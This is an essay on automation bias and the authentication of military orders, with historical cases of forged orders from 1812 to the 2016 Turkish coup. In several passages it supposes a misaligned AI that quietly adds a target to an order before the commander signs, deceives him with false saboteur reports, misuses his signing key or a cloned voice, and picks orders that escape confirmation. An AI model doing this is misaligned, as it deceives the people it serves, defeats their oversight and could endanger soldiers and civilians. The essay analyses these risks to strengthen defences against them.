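In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an Army conference in Washington that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". He said he wanted to make better decisions at the right time, and was using ChatGPT to help build models of how he makes decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness. He did not say that it had chosen a course of action in an operation or written an order, though some headlines presented him as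 letting it make military decisions.

If an officer followed a chatbot's advice on an operation, his soldiers would have no way to know. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that people already defer to computer outputs, and that they defer even more to chatbots because chatbots imitate human expression so well that people credit them with human judgement. They think the danger lies in leaders ceding responsibility, and they dismiss the idea of AI escaping human control. But a leader used to ceding decisions would also be easier for a misaligned AI to steer.

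### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the aid's competence was described also affected how much they relied on the advice.

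The participants were members of the public, and the aircraft were on a screen. Still, the result is worrying for armies that are now giving AI tools to hundreds of thousands of people, because a short introductory course might produce the users who defer most to the AI.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). More than 500 students and online volunteers played drone operators who had to decide from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy, and whether to fire. A robot or on-screen agent then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had little information besides the brief images, so the results apply more to snap judgements than to the decisions of an officer with a file to read.

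There are fewer experiments on serving officers, and they tend to measure attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) that they could support adopting AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. Their attitudes are somewhat reassuring, but the finding doesn't show how they would act with a queue of recommendations to handle before a deadline.

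Airline pilots are a closer comparison than students because they train for years to cross-check their instruments. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested 25 of them in a simulator, using a false automated warning of an engine fire that the other indicators did not support. The pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, although pilots had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so.

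People can also trust automation too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to spot camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was more accurate than they were. Officers who see an AI make one obvious mistake might therefore avoid following its bad advice for a while, but they might ignore its good advice too.

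### Why good advice weakens checking

In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a cursor and managed fuel on a simulated flight while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths if it alternated between high and low. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. So they were able to check the gauges, but they shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

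It is reasonable for officers to check recommendations less carefully when errors are rare. If an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day and one in ten is wrong, careful checking finds about five errors a day, so the effort seems worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, the officer finds about one error every twenty working days, and the rest of the checks feel wasted while more urgent work piles up.

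Officers may also overestimate the system's reliability, because targeting errors often stay hidden. An officer who approves a strike on a man wrongly marked as a militant may never learn of the mistake, and the military may record the strike as a success.

### Remedies

Hill and Gerras doubt that officers will have more time to review recommendations, which seems the obvious remedy for a 20-second check. In high-intensity war, they argue, overloaded officers will bundle many recommendations into one approval, defer to the AI, or change the system's settings without permission. Human control would then be an illusion, and an AI that decided alone might do better. Their argument is convincing for air defence, where missiles arrive in minutes. It fits Minab poorly, because the school had been separate from the base for years and Washington chose when the war would start. Bloomberg's sources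 say that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets, so the hurry was largely self-imposed.

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at evidence they haven't already seen. According to Semafor's report, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

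Many proposals therefore ask the system to show its reasons, but experiments on this have had mixed results. Dzindolet's students trusted the detector more once they learned why it might err, even when it did not deserve the trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A misaligned system could also write convincing reasons for a bad recommendation. It would be safer to show facts that someone can check elsewhere, such as the date of the imagery, the number of separate sources and the score of the runner-up. The imagery behind the Minab target was about seven years old, according to a New York Times report that Bloomberg cited, and displaying the date prominently might have stopped someone from approving the target.

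An independent second system could catch errors that the first one misses. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. They are probably worth having, but their errors aren't independent of the first system's. If two systems each miss 10% of errors for unrelated reasons, both miss only 1%, but if they rely on the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same errors and the second adds little. The 2019 note was a better second source than another program would have been, because it came from a person who had looked at the site, but it wasn't used in the targeting process.

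None of this means that officers should override machines by default. Kahn (2025), *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes crashes more likely. She trusts testing, training and well-designed procedures more than involving a human in every decision. But the Navy can test a catapult launch thousands of times and see at once whether the aircraft flew, while nobody gets such clear feedback on which buildings to strike.

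Experiments support making officers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar procedures with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The procedures reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice compared with simple explanations, although participants liked them least. The method doesn't always work, since Holbrook's volunteers also committed first and then deferred to the machine. But it leaves a record of each reversal, so a headquarters could review officers who reverse themselves every time the software disagrees. Linda Skitka and colleagues also found that people who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors (2000).

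Recorded dissent works only if it reaches the person who decides. The analyst at Minab in effect recorded a disagreement with the database seven years before the strike. If that note had been attached to the target's entry, whoever approved the strike would have had to read it and sign despite it.

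## What order authentication verifies and what it cannot

An officer's decision has to travel to units that never saw the reasoning behind it, and those units need a way to tell that the order is genuine. Armies developed authentication against an enemy who breaks into a radio net or sends false papers. A soldier who receives an order might want to know five different things about it:

1. **Sender:** is the sender who he claims to be?
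2. **Text:** has anyone altered the order since he sent it?
3. **Authority:** is he entitled to give this order?
4. **Lawfulness:** is the order lawful?
5. **Understanding:** did he understand the order, and did he mean it?

The technical methods are good at checking who sent an order and what its text says. They are much less useful for checking whether the order was authorized, and almost useless for checking whether it is lawful or was understood.

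### Paper, radio and formal messages

A written order ends with a signature block. In the US Army's format, the commander signs, or a staff officer signs on the commander's behalf and a named official authenticates the copy. Army publications carry a similar pair of names. The authentication page of the Army manual *Operations* (2001) shows that the Chief of Staff issued it by order of the Secretary of the Army, and an administrative assistant's name appears below under the word "Official". The second name gives the reader another person to ask, but it helps little if the reader asks nobody. In 1812, for example, a French general used forged papers to take over troops in Paris.

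Even a genuine signature may cover text that the commander has not read closely. Marine Corps University's *7-41 Signature*, a lesson on writing orders, tells commanders to review and sign the basic order but does not require them to sign every annex. It also says that commanders commonly sign before the staff have found all the gaps and contradictions.

Radio operators authenticate by challenge and reply, in which one station sends a challenge and the other must answer correctly from codes that both hold. A U.S. Army field manual describes the purpose as protecting a communications system against fraudulent transmissions. Army instructions call for authentication when, for example, someone on the net directs a unit to change its location. A correct reply shows that the other station has the current codes, but not who is speaking or whether the instructions that follow are sensible or legal.

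A formal message goes out in the name of a headquarters, so armies usually have one person draft it and another, an authorized officer, release it. Of these methods, only this one is designed mainly to check authority. But an officer may have the authority to release a message without having the authority to order what is in it. For instance, a personnel chief may announce postings but cannot order a tank battalion to move.

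### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature lets a recipient check the sender and the text together. The sender's software computes a hash, a number derived from the entire message, so that changing a single comma gives a different number. It then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use, to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret.

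In RSA, one of the common methods, the signature s on a hash h is

s = h^d mod n

where d is the private key and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient computes s^e mod n, using the public numbers e and n, and compares the answer with the hash of the message that arrived.

In a small example, n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, and the order's hash is 5. The signature is the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 33, which is 14. The recipient cubes 14 to get 2,744 and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone changed the order on the way and its hash became 6, the calculation would still give 5, and the recipient's software would reject the order. To sign the changed version, the forger would need d. Anyone can work out d here by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but in real systems n typically has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such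 a number on today's computers.

A certificate from a trusted issuer links a public key to a named person, and the issuer can revoke the certificate if the matching private key is lost. American service members generally carry their private keys on an identity card that they unlock with a PIN.

A valid signature therefore proves that a person or program with access to the private key signed exactly this text. It is also good evidence of who sent the order, provided nobody else could use the key. It does not establish who wrote the order or whether the key's owner read it.

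| Method | Sender | Text | Authority | Lawfulness | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed paper order | Partly, if the reader knows the signature | Only by comparison with the original | Gives the signer's claimed post | No | Suggests approval |
| Radio challenge and reply | Shows only that the station has the codes | No | No | No | No |
| Release authority | Names the releasing officer | No | Yes for sending the message, not always for giving the order | No | No |
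| Digital signature | Yes, if nobody else can use the key | Yes | Only if another record ties the signer to the post | No | No |
| Military lawyer's review | No | No | Sometimes | Gives an opinion on the facts as stated | No |
| Separate-channel confirmation | Yes, if the channel is really independent | For the parts read back | Partly | No | Partly |

### An AI's draft with a genuine signature

In the earlier protection annex example, a model added the telephone exchange to the three sites the commander had named. The commander signs the complete order, including its annexes, with his own card, so the hash his software computes covers the added site. The battalion's software computes the same hash, finds that the signature matches, and traces the certificate to the brigade commander, who is entitled to post guards in his own area. The right officer releases the message, and the radio operator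 gives the correct reply when a battalion calls to acknowledge.

All of these checks give the correct answer, because the commander did sign this text. A signature reveals only changes made after signing, and the model changed the order before that. The signature also protects the model's change, so if a clerk at the battalion suspected the fourth site and deleted it, the software would report tampering.

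Military tradition also treats an order the commander signs as his own, whoever drafted it. Under the U.S. Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940), the commander alone is responsible for everything the unit does and cannot shift that responsibility to the staff. The rule is sensible, since a battalion can't investigate who typed each paragraph. But whether the commander understands the order depends entirely on his own reading of it before he signs.

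If an AI agent gained the use of the commander's key, it could sign an order he had never seen. The signature would still be valid, but a telephone call to the commander would reveal that he had not issued the order.

### Turkey, 15 July 2016

Turkish officers gave illegitimate orders through a genuine military system during the failed coup of 2016. They seized the General Staff headquarters in Ankara and captured its chief, General Hulusi Akar, and his deputy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *The moment the coup attempt started to foil*, they then sent three messages to units across the country through MEDAS, the armed forces' message and document system.

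| Time | Message | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:28 | Appointments | Named and promoted officers to senior posts that other people already held |
| 21:53 | Participations | Assigned units their parts in the coup |
| 22:21 | Martial law directive | Announced that a "Peace at Home Council" had taken power, and told all units to apply martial law at once |

*15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi Başarılı Olsaydı!*, an article in the pro-government magazine Kriter, gives the directive's time as 22:15 and describes its signature blocks. These list a staff colonel, Cemil Turhan, as the drafter and Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç, the personnel chief, as the authorising officer. Earlier drafts had named Akar as the council's chairman, but he refused, so the plotters sent the directive under the chairman's title with no name. They still claimed that the armed forces had formed the council within a unified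 chain of command.

The directive was technically genuine, since it came from the General Staff's own system and carried the names of real officers who meant to send it. But it was unauthorized and unlawful, and General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, later called it a "fake order". Hürriyet Daily News reports that recipients understood messages marked "Thunderbolt", the highest level of urgency, to come from the Chief of Staff or on his behalf, and that Partigöç had no power to send them after working hours. The content was also extraordinary, since by Kriter's account the directive dissolved parliament and dismissed every provincial governor.

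#### Who complied

Some of the plotters ran a WhatsApp group that night, and trbrtc and hasavrat (2016) translated its messages for the investigative site Bellingcat in *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group*. At 21:45 a colonel reported that staff at AKOM, a centre in Istanbul that his unit was seizing, were following orders. At 21:57 a major wrote that police at the second Bosphorus bridge were obeying, and at 22:06 another claimed that most of the Istanbul police chief's deputies had complied. At 22:44 the police at Atatürk Airport were said to be cooperating.

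These are the plotters' own reports and are probably optimistic. Most of them predate the martial law directive, so the people concerned can't have been obeying it. They were dealing with armed soldiers in front of them or with an officer on the telephone. Persuasion didn't always work even in person. At 21:29 the group's organiser asked for help for an officer who "cannot convince his unit".

Later in the night a colonel wrote that the 5th and 2nd Corps had been assigned to reinforce Istanbul. Another put the plotters' strength at 20,000, including units from Thrace, the region west of the city. That figure seems to have included troops from corps that refused.

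#### Who refused

Dündar gave his account to a parliamentary commission, whose official transcript is TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2016). Istanbul's police chief telephoned him at home at about 21:40 to ask why soldiers were involved in strange incidents near the Bosphorus, and called again about armed soldiers on the bridge. Dündar knew nothing about either. He set off for the bridge at about 22:20 and on the way rang four superiors, including Akar, to report, but none answered.

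After about 22:45 Dündar called his two corps commanders outside Istanbul. The 5th Corps commander told him the directive had arrived. Both commanders said they would not carry it out and were staying within the chain of command, and Dündar ordered them to keep their troops in barracks. A 5th Corps unit at Lüleburgaz tried to leave, but the corps commander stopped it. Another then drove towards Istanbul and got as far as the motorway toll booths, where the authorities had blocked the road. Dündar did not say whether its officers believed the directive or belonged to the plot.

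Hürriyet Daily News credits Dündar with being the first commander to notice that the messages were irregular, but his testimony suggests that he already suspected a coup when he heard of the directive. He suspected one because the police had called him twice, soldiers on the bridge had fired into the air when he approached, and his superiors weren't answering. The news of the directive made him certain, but a series of telephone calls outside the message system had exposed the plot to him.

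The plotters apparently understood the danger of such calls. At 22:18 one colonel told another officer in the group not to answer the phone, and within a minute two others reported that they were ignoring calls from commanders. The plotters also tried repeatedly to seize Dündar. By his account, four or five men searched his house fifteen or twenty minutes after he left.

A high-ranking source told Hürriyet Daily News that many units might have been deceived, at least at first, if the plotters had got the formalities right. That is plausible for the assignments sent at 21:53, which could have looked like an emergency deployment. It is less plausible for the directive, which would still have announced a coup even with a perfect signature block. A language model would probably have filled in the block correctly, so armies shouldn't count on finding that kind of mistake.

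The coup failed for larger reasons. Gürsoy, in *The 15 July 2016 Failed Coup and the Security Sector*, attributes the failure mainly to opposition within the military, and thinks that televised statements by Dündar and political leaders kept other officers from joining. The plotters had also moved the start forward from 3 a.m. after an informer alerted the intelligence service, so they began while the streets were full. The Institute for the Study of War (2016) found that most plotters were low- to mid-ranking officers without broad support from their superiors.

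Parts of the story are disputed. The government blames the coup attempt on the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied any involvement. *Erdoğan's coup crackdown remade Turkey*, from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile group critical of the government, challenges the official account of Akar as a loyal hostage. If that account is wrong, his refusal to sign may need another explanation, but this would not change what the corps commanders did.

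Loyal soldiers also faced an authentication problem. Dündar had an armoured brigade ready to enter Istanbul but held it back, partly because its soldiers would have struggled to prove to the crowds that they were not with the coup.

### The US Army's command-system memo

A soldier usually learns that a digital signature is valid from a mark on a screen, so the check is only as trustworthy as the system that displays it. In September 2025 the US Army found serious faults in a prototype of one such system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which was designed to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract.

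The memo, dated 5 September, came from Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. It found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Mike Stone of Reuters reports that Chiulli wrote "we cannot see what users are doing" and that the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. He advised treating the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

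The Defense Post reports that any authorised user could access every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the Army would have had trouble tracing misuse. Some outside companies' applications had not been through a full security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others still under review had more than 200 each.

The memo concerned access and software security, but its findings bear directly on order authentication. If every user can open every application, the system does little to enforce who may issue which orders, and if nobody can see what users do, an investigator can't establish afterwards which account produced an order. The memo did not report a forged order, and the published accounts do not mention a misaligned AI, but an AI agent inside such a system would have faced few restrictions and left a poor record of its actions.

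The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the service had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities, as Collins (2025) reported. In the Reuters report carried by The Sunday Guardian, he said that many of the issues took only days or weeks to fix, though one application still had vulnerabilities. In fairness to the Army, this was an early prototype, and reviews are meant to find such faults.

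By August 2026 the Army was describing its security checks as a continuous process. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, and that Army Cyber Command had run defence assessments alongside testing for a year. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an article on the system's large test in July 2026, calls the system "ready to scale". These assurances all come from the Army, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

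### Calling the sender

Calling the sender on a separate channel to confirm an order would catch some orders that pass every check inside a compromised system, provided the recipient takes the sender's number from the unit's own directory and not from the message. The call can expose a stolen key, a hijacked account or a forged signature.

The Turkish news site bianet used a civilian version of this check in 2025, when it received two forged court orders by email, both demanding that it remove articles. The documents looked official and one carried a verification code, but the national judicial database had no record of either ruling or of the code. Such a check works only if the second channel is independent of the first. If an AI controlled the database or the telephone exchange as well as the email, or could answer in the commander's cloned voice, the second channel would confirm the false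 order.

#### What it costs

The time needed to confirm an order by telephone depends on who calls whom. In a brigade with five battalions of five companies each, where each call lasts five minutes, the brigade commander would spend 25 minutes on the telephone if every battalion called him, and more than two further hours if all 25 companies called him too. The companies could call their own battalion commanders instead, which would add only 25 minutes because the battalions can work at the same time. But such a call confirms only that the battalion commander passed the order on, and he may have received a forgery himself.

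Twenty-five minutes is a short delay for an operation that a staff has spent most of a day planning. But for an artillery mission or an air defence warning, the delay from a five-minute call may lead to deaths, and radio silence or jamming can make the call impossible. There is also pressure to act faster. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the goal of AI in command as "human decisions at machine speed".

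Armies could reasonably require a call for a short list of unusual orders, such as moving troops into a city, replacing commanders, detaining officials or cutting civilian communications. All three Turkish messages would have required one. A misaligned AI would then have a reason to give orders that aren't on the list, and the order to guard a telephone exchange might well not be on it.

Armies also need a rule for when nobody answers. Dündar treated silence as a warning, and his corps commanders kept their troops in barracks. That was the right default in a coup, but it could be disastrous during an invasion, when headquarters may be silent because the enemy has destroyed it. If circumstances changed so that a subordinate could neither carry out an order nor report the problem, the 1940 manual told him to act on his own judgement and the commander's known policy. An officer who knows that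 policy well can also recognise an order that doesn't fit it.

#### When the commander is deceived

If a model has added a fourth site to the annex without the commander's knowledge, calling him may still help, but only if the caller reads out the details. He will say yes if asked whether he ordered his battalions to protect key sites, but asking whether he wants a company at the telephone exchange may remind him that he named only three places. Few callers would read back a whole annex, so they would do best to ask about whatever takes the most troops or seems hardest to explain.

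Reading back the details fails if the AI deceived the commander with false reports of saboteurs, because he chose the site himself and will confirm every detail. The battalion will trust the order more after the call, and a second call to him would add nothing. To uncover the deception, the battalion would have to ask where the reports came from and send someone to the exchange to look.

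## Forged and impersonated orders before AI

Impostors have used far simpler tools than AI to get soldiers to obey false orders, including forged decrees in Paris in 1812, a second-hand uniform near Berlin in 1906, and radio voices over Germany from 1943. Unlike a commander who lies to his own troops, these impostors had to fake their authority as well as their orders.

### General Malet, 1812

In October 1812, while Napoleon was in Moscow, the French police were holding General Claude-François de Malet in a private asylum in Paris. Malet was a republican who had plotted against Napoleon before. On the night of the 22nd he unlocked the garden door and left. He put on a general's uniform and dressed a corporal as his aide-de-camp, and a law student in a tricolour sash posed as a police commissioner. According to LeMay's *The Conspiracy of General Malet, 1812*, both companions later said they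 hardly knew where they were going.

Malet had also forged a decree of the Senate. *Histoire des deux conspirations du général Malet* (Hamel, 1873), a partisan history that admires him, prints it from his handwritten draft. The decree describes an emergency session on the evening of 22 October, at which the senators are told that Napoleon died outside Moscow on the 7th. Its nineteen articles abolish the imperial government, appoint a provisional one and give Malet command of the troops in Paris. They also cover smaller matters, such as what members of the Legion of Honour may wear. Malet wrote to commanders individually and assigned some buildings to particular companies.

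The publisher's description of Lentz's *La conspiration du général Malet* calls the forgeries crude, but Hamel thought anyone could have fallen for them. Their timing may have mattered more than their quality, since the public had heard nothing from the army for over two weeks.

At about four in the morning Malet reached the barracks of the 10th Cohort, a National Guard unit whose men had disabilities such as flat feet (Dague, 1996, *Henri Clarke, Minister of War, and the Malet Conspiracy*). Its commander, Colonel Gabriel Soulier, was ill in bed. Malet introduced himself as General Lamotte, bringing orders from General Malet, and the false commissioner read them aloud while Soulier dressed. Lamotte was a real general, and Soulier did not learn that his visitor had been Malet until the eve of his trial.

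The letter told Soulier to assemble the cohort quickly and silently and to do as Lamotte said. It also told him not to send for officers who were away from the barracks, and to have sergeant-majors lead any company without an officer. This kept away several officers who might have asked questions.

Malet also wrote in his letter that his messengers could be recognised by a card with the same round stamp as the letter, bearing an L. A matching stamp could prove only that both papers came from the same forger, but the soldiers enforced the rule strictly. At police headquarters later that morning, they used bayonets to stop police agents who tried to leave without a card.

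Malet may well have got past the sentries with the genuine password and countersign, since the corporal playing the aide-de-camp belonged to the Paris Guard and could have known both. The popular story that the words that night were "conspiracy" and "revolution" comes from an accomplice, the abbé Lafon, and is probably false. Hamel points out that the army always used a man's name and a town with the same initial, and gives the real countersign as Compiègne.

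#### Soulier's promotion

The letter promoted Soulier to general and mentioned a draft for 100,000 francs to cover his troops' pay, along with a separate reward for him. The promotion gave him a personal reason to hope the news was true. It also made the story more believable, since people would expect a new government to reshuffle its commanders. And it separated him from most of his men, because his new post was at the Hôtel de Ville, the city hall. Malet marched off with five companies, about a thousand men, and left Soulier one company as an escort.

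But Malet offered inducements all over Paris, and they are a poor guide to who obeyed.

| Recipient | What the papers gave him | What he did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonel Soulier, 10th Cohort | Promotion, money for pay, a reward | Put his troops at Malet's disposal |
| Colonel Rabbe, Paris Guard | Promotion | Sent his companies to the posts Malet had assigned |
| Count Frochot, prefect of the Seine | A seat in the provisional government | Had a room prepared for its first meeting |
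| General Hulin, garrison commander | Dismissal and arrest | Asked to see the orders |
| Colonel Doucet, garrison chief of staff | Promotion and 100,000 francs for expenses | Arrested Malet |

Rabbe nearly fainted at the news of Napoleon's death, and Soulier, an old soldier, was proud of having met him. Whittaker (2007), in *Political conspiracy in Napoleonic France*, takes the officers' readiness to follow Malet as a sign of how fragile the Empire was. Their readiness does suggest that few of them thought of the dynasty. But their loyalty to Napoleon himself gave them no reason to resist, because they believed he was dead.

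#### How far he got

Malet then went to La Force prison and freed two generals, Victor Lahorie and Maximilian-Joseph Guidal. Dague finds no evidence that either knew of a plot. They took some of the troops to arrest Savary, the minister of police. Guidal was supposed to arrest the minister of war, Henri Clarke, but had a grudge against Savary and went after him instead. By Hamel's account, Savary jumped from the cab on the way to La Force, but passers-by took him for an escaping criminal and handed him back. He was in a cell there by about eight. The soldiers also jailed the prefect of police.

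When Hulin asked to see the orders dismissing him, Malet shot him in the face and left him for dead, though Hulin survived. Malet then crossed to the garrison headquarters, where Colonel Jean Doucet had already received Malet's letter.

In Dague's account, Doucet knew that Napoleon had written to Clarke and Hulin since 7 October, the supposed date of his death, and that the Senate had not met on the 22nd. He also recognised Malet as the conspirator from the asylum. He had Malet seized and gagged and sent the cohort back to barracks, and by nine o'clock the coup was over. Hamel, who despised Doucet, writes that Doucet's assistant Laborde told Malet he ought to be under surveillance. In both accounts, Malet's identity finally gave him away, though Doucet may have been suspicious since reading the letter.

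It would have been hard to find a better false date for Napoleon's death than 7 October. When Clarke reported the plot to Napoleon on 24 October, the special courier took thirteen days, arriving on 6 November. News of a death much after the 7th could therefore hardly have reached Paris by the 22nd. An earlier death would have contradicted even more letters.

A military court tried the conspirators alongside the officers they had deceived. Dague writes that it convicted all twenty-three defendants and that all but Rabbe and one other were shot on 31 October. Other accounts date the executions of Malet, Lahorie and Guidal to 29 October.

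Soulier was among those shot, although he had taken part unwittingly. His promotion probably did not help his defence, because it made him look as if he stood to gain. An official on the tribunal protested that the garrison had been duped and was not disloyal. Napoleon at first suspected a wide conspiracy because he could not believe that one man had fooled so many officers.

### The Captain of Köpenick, 1906

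Wilhelm Voigt took command of soldiers without showing them any papers. He was a 57-year-old shoemaker with a long prison record, and he had put together a Prussian Guards captain's uniform from pieces he found in second-hand shops. On 16 October 1906 he stopped four grenadiers and a sergeant on their way back to barracks near Berlin and told them to follow him. He sent the sergeant to report to his superiors, collected six more soldiers from a shooting range, and took the men by train to the town of Köpenick.

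There he occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor and the treasurer for corruption. He took 4,002 marks and 37 pfennigs from the treasury and left a receipt, which he signed with the name of a former prison warden. Some of the soldiers escorted the prisoners to a guardhouse in Berlin. Voigt told the rest to stay at their posts for half an hour, then went to the station, changed his clothes and disappeared.

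The mayor reportedly asked for a warrant, and Voigt pointed to his soldiers' bayonets as his authority. G. K. Chesterton wrote in a London magazine that month that anyone should have known no soldier would talk like that. Perhaps the mayor had doubts too, but he was facing armed men who believed Voigt was a real captain.

Voigt took precautions much like Malet's. He dismissed the sergeant, the most senior person who might have questioned him, and had the post office block calls to Berlin for an hour. The Turkish plotters of 2016 similarly ignored calls from commanders. A forger has to prevent any call to headquarters that would expose him, so an order that isolates its recipients is suspicious for that reason alone.

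Voigt's uniform and orders did not expose him while he was in Köpenick. The police caught him ten days later because a former cellmate who knew of his plans informed on him. A court sentenced him to four years in prison, and the Kaiser pardoned him in 1908. Claims that the Kaiser found the affair amusing are hearsay. Many people know the story from Carl Zuckmayer's 1931 play, which is not a reliable record.

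A fair explanation of the episode is that soldiers anywhere get most of their orders from people whose authority they have never checked. British newspapers treated it as proof of German reverence for uniforms, but French troops had done far more for Malet. Voigt had only about ten soldiers for an afternoon, and he gave them no order that would have made them ask who had sent him.

### Operation Corona, 1943–1945

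Radio let an impostor give orders without a uniform, and even from another country. German night fighters relied on ground controllers to direct them by voice towards British bombers. On the night of 22–23 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel, German speakers in Britain began posing as those controllers. Many of the impostors were Jews who had fled Nazi Germany, as Secret WW2's *Operation Corona* recounts.

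Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* explains how the deception worked. During each raid, the transmitting stations stood by while RAF Kingsdown, a listening station in Kent, waited for the German controllers to come on the air. Kingsdown noted their frequency, which then went to Rugby. Rugby and another station, Leafield, transmitted on it with enough power for the signal to pass as the controllers' own. The impostors needed only the frequency, a strong signal and convincing German, so nobody had to break a code.

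The RAF's false controllers told Luftwaffe pilots to land immediately, patrol somewhere else or fly the wrong course, according to *Operation Corona*, a page from Southern Methodist University's physics department. The Luftwaffe responded by replacing its male controllers with women. The RAF then put German-speaking members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force on the air.

The German countermeasure was weak because the British could also find women who spoke German. A secret code word would have been harder to copy, but the pilot would have had to ask the speaker for it and wait for an answer while the bombers flew on.

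There is little measured evidence of what Corona achieved. Phillips (2023), in *Eighty years ago this week Britain's Aspidistra transmitter attacks German morale*, writes that Corona disrupted the fighter defences at Kassel. The bombers dropped 1,800 tons of bombs there, killed more than 5,000 people and destroyed 61% of the buildings. Those figures don't show how much of the damage depended on the false orders. The RAF was also jamming German fighter frequencies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the false orders from that of the jamming.

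German controllers could also misdirect fighters through their own mistakes. In 1943 they mistook a raid on Düren for a diversion and expected the real attack first at Schweinfurt, then at the Leuna refinery, then at the Škoda works in Plzeň. They sent up fighters everywhere, and the fighters' engines sounded like more bombers. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, sent everyone involved an ironic telegram congratulating them on defending "the fortress of Koepenick".

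A historian could isolate Corona's effect only by comparing similar raids with and without it, or by finding out which instructions individual pilots followed. The best indirect evidence is that the Luftwaffe changed its controllers, which it is unlikely to have done over a minor nuisance. The RAF also kept the operation going until the end of the war, though armed forces sometimes continue operations that don't work.

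Corona could do harm even after the pilots knew about it, because they still had to judge whether each new voice was genuine. A pilot who heard two controllers contradict each other might lose minutes deciding between them, or ignore the real one. Malet's scheme, by contrast, collapsed once the garrison's staff knew the truth.

Britain also ran a station, under the propagandist Sefton Delmer, that posed as an official German broadcaster. Phillips describes how it mixed defeatist messages with light music, sports news and real speeches by Hitler. Its best-known claim was that units in France that did well at drill were more likely to go to the Russian front. The aim was to make soldiers careless without giving them orders, so they had no order to confirm.

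### Form and content

A forged order can be wrong in its form (the seal, handwriting, uniform, voice or messenger) or in its content, if it contradicts something the recipient knows. The three cases included clues of both kinds, and people missed many of them.

| Clue | Kind | Who acted on it | Would better forgery remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malet's papers were crude, if his critics are right | Form | Apparently nobody | Yes |
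| Malet was a known conspirator | Form | Doucet and Laborde | Yes, if a stranger delivers the order or nobody does |
| Napoleon had written letters after his "death" | Content | Doucet | Only if the forger knows about the letters |
| The Senate had not met | Content | Doucet | No, the forger needs a different story |
| Napoleon's son should have succeeded him | Content | Nobody who obeyed | No, unless the forger changes the plan |
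| Voigt did not talk like an officer | Form | Nobody | Yes |
| A man's voice came on after the Luftwaffe had switched to women | Form | German pilots, for a time | Yes |
| A controller told pilots to land during a raid | Content | Unknown | No, because landing them was the purpose |

Better forgery would remove almost every clue in an order's form that it is fake. An AI system given enough genuine orders could reproduce their layout, abbreviations and tone, and no impostor would appear in person for a staff officer to recognise. The exception is any feature that depends on a secret, such as a private key, which a forger would have to steal.

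Factual errors are harder for a forger to avoid, but some come only from ignorance. Malet didn't know what the war ministry had received from Moscow. A forger who could read the ministry's correspondence would have seen the problem with the date and perhaps invented a different emergency. An AI working inside a headquarters could have that kind of access, so armies should not assume that a forged order will contain a checkable error.

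Other errors come from what the forger wants. Under the Empire's constitution the crown passed to Napoleon's infant son, so Napoleon's death was no reason to abolish the government. Frochot read the decree carefully and, as Hamel observes, made no remark on this. Malet could have avoided the contradiction by proclaiming the boy emperor, but he wanted to end the Empire. A forger can make an order fit the facts better by asking for something less extraordinary, but then gains less from it. An order to guard a telephone exchange, for example, contradicts very little that a soldier knows.

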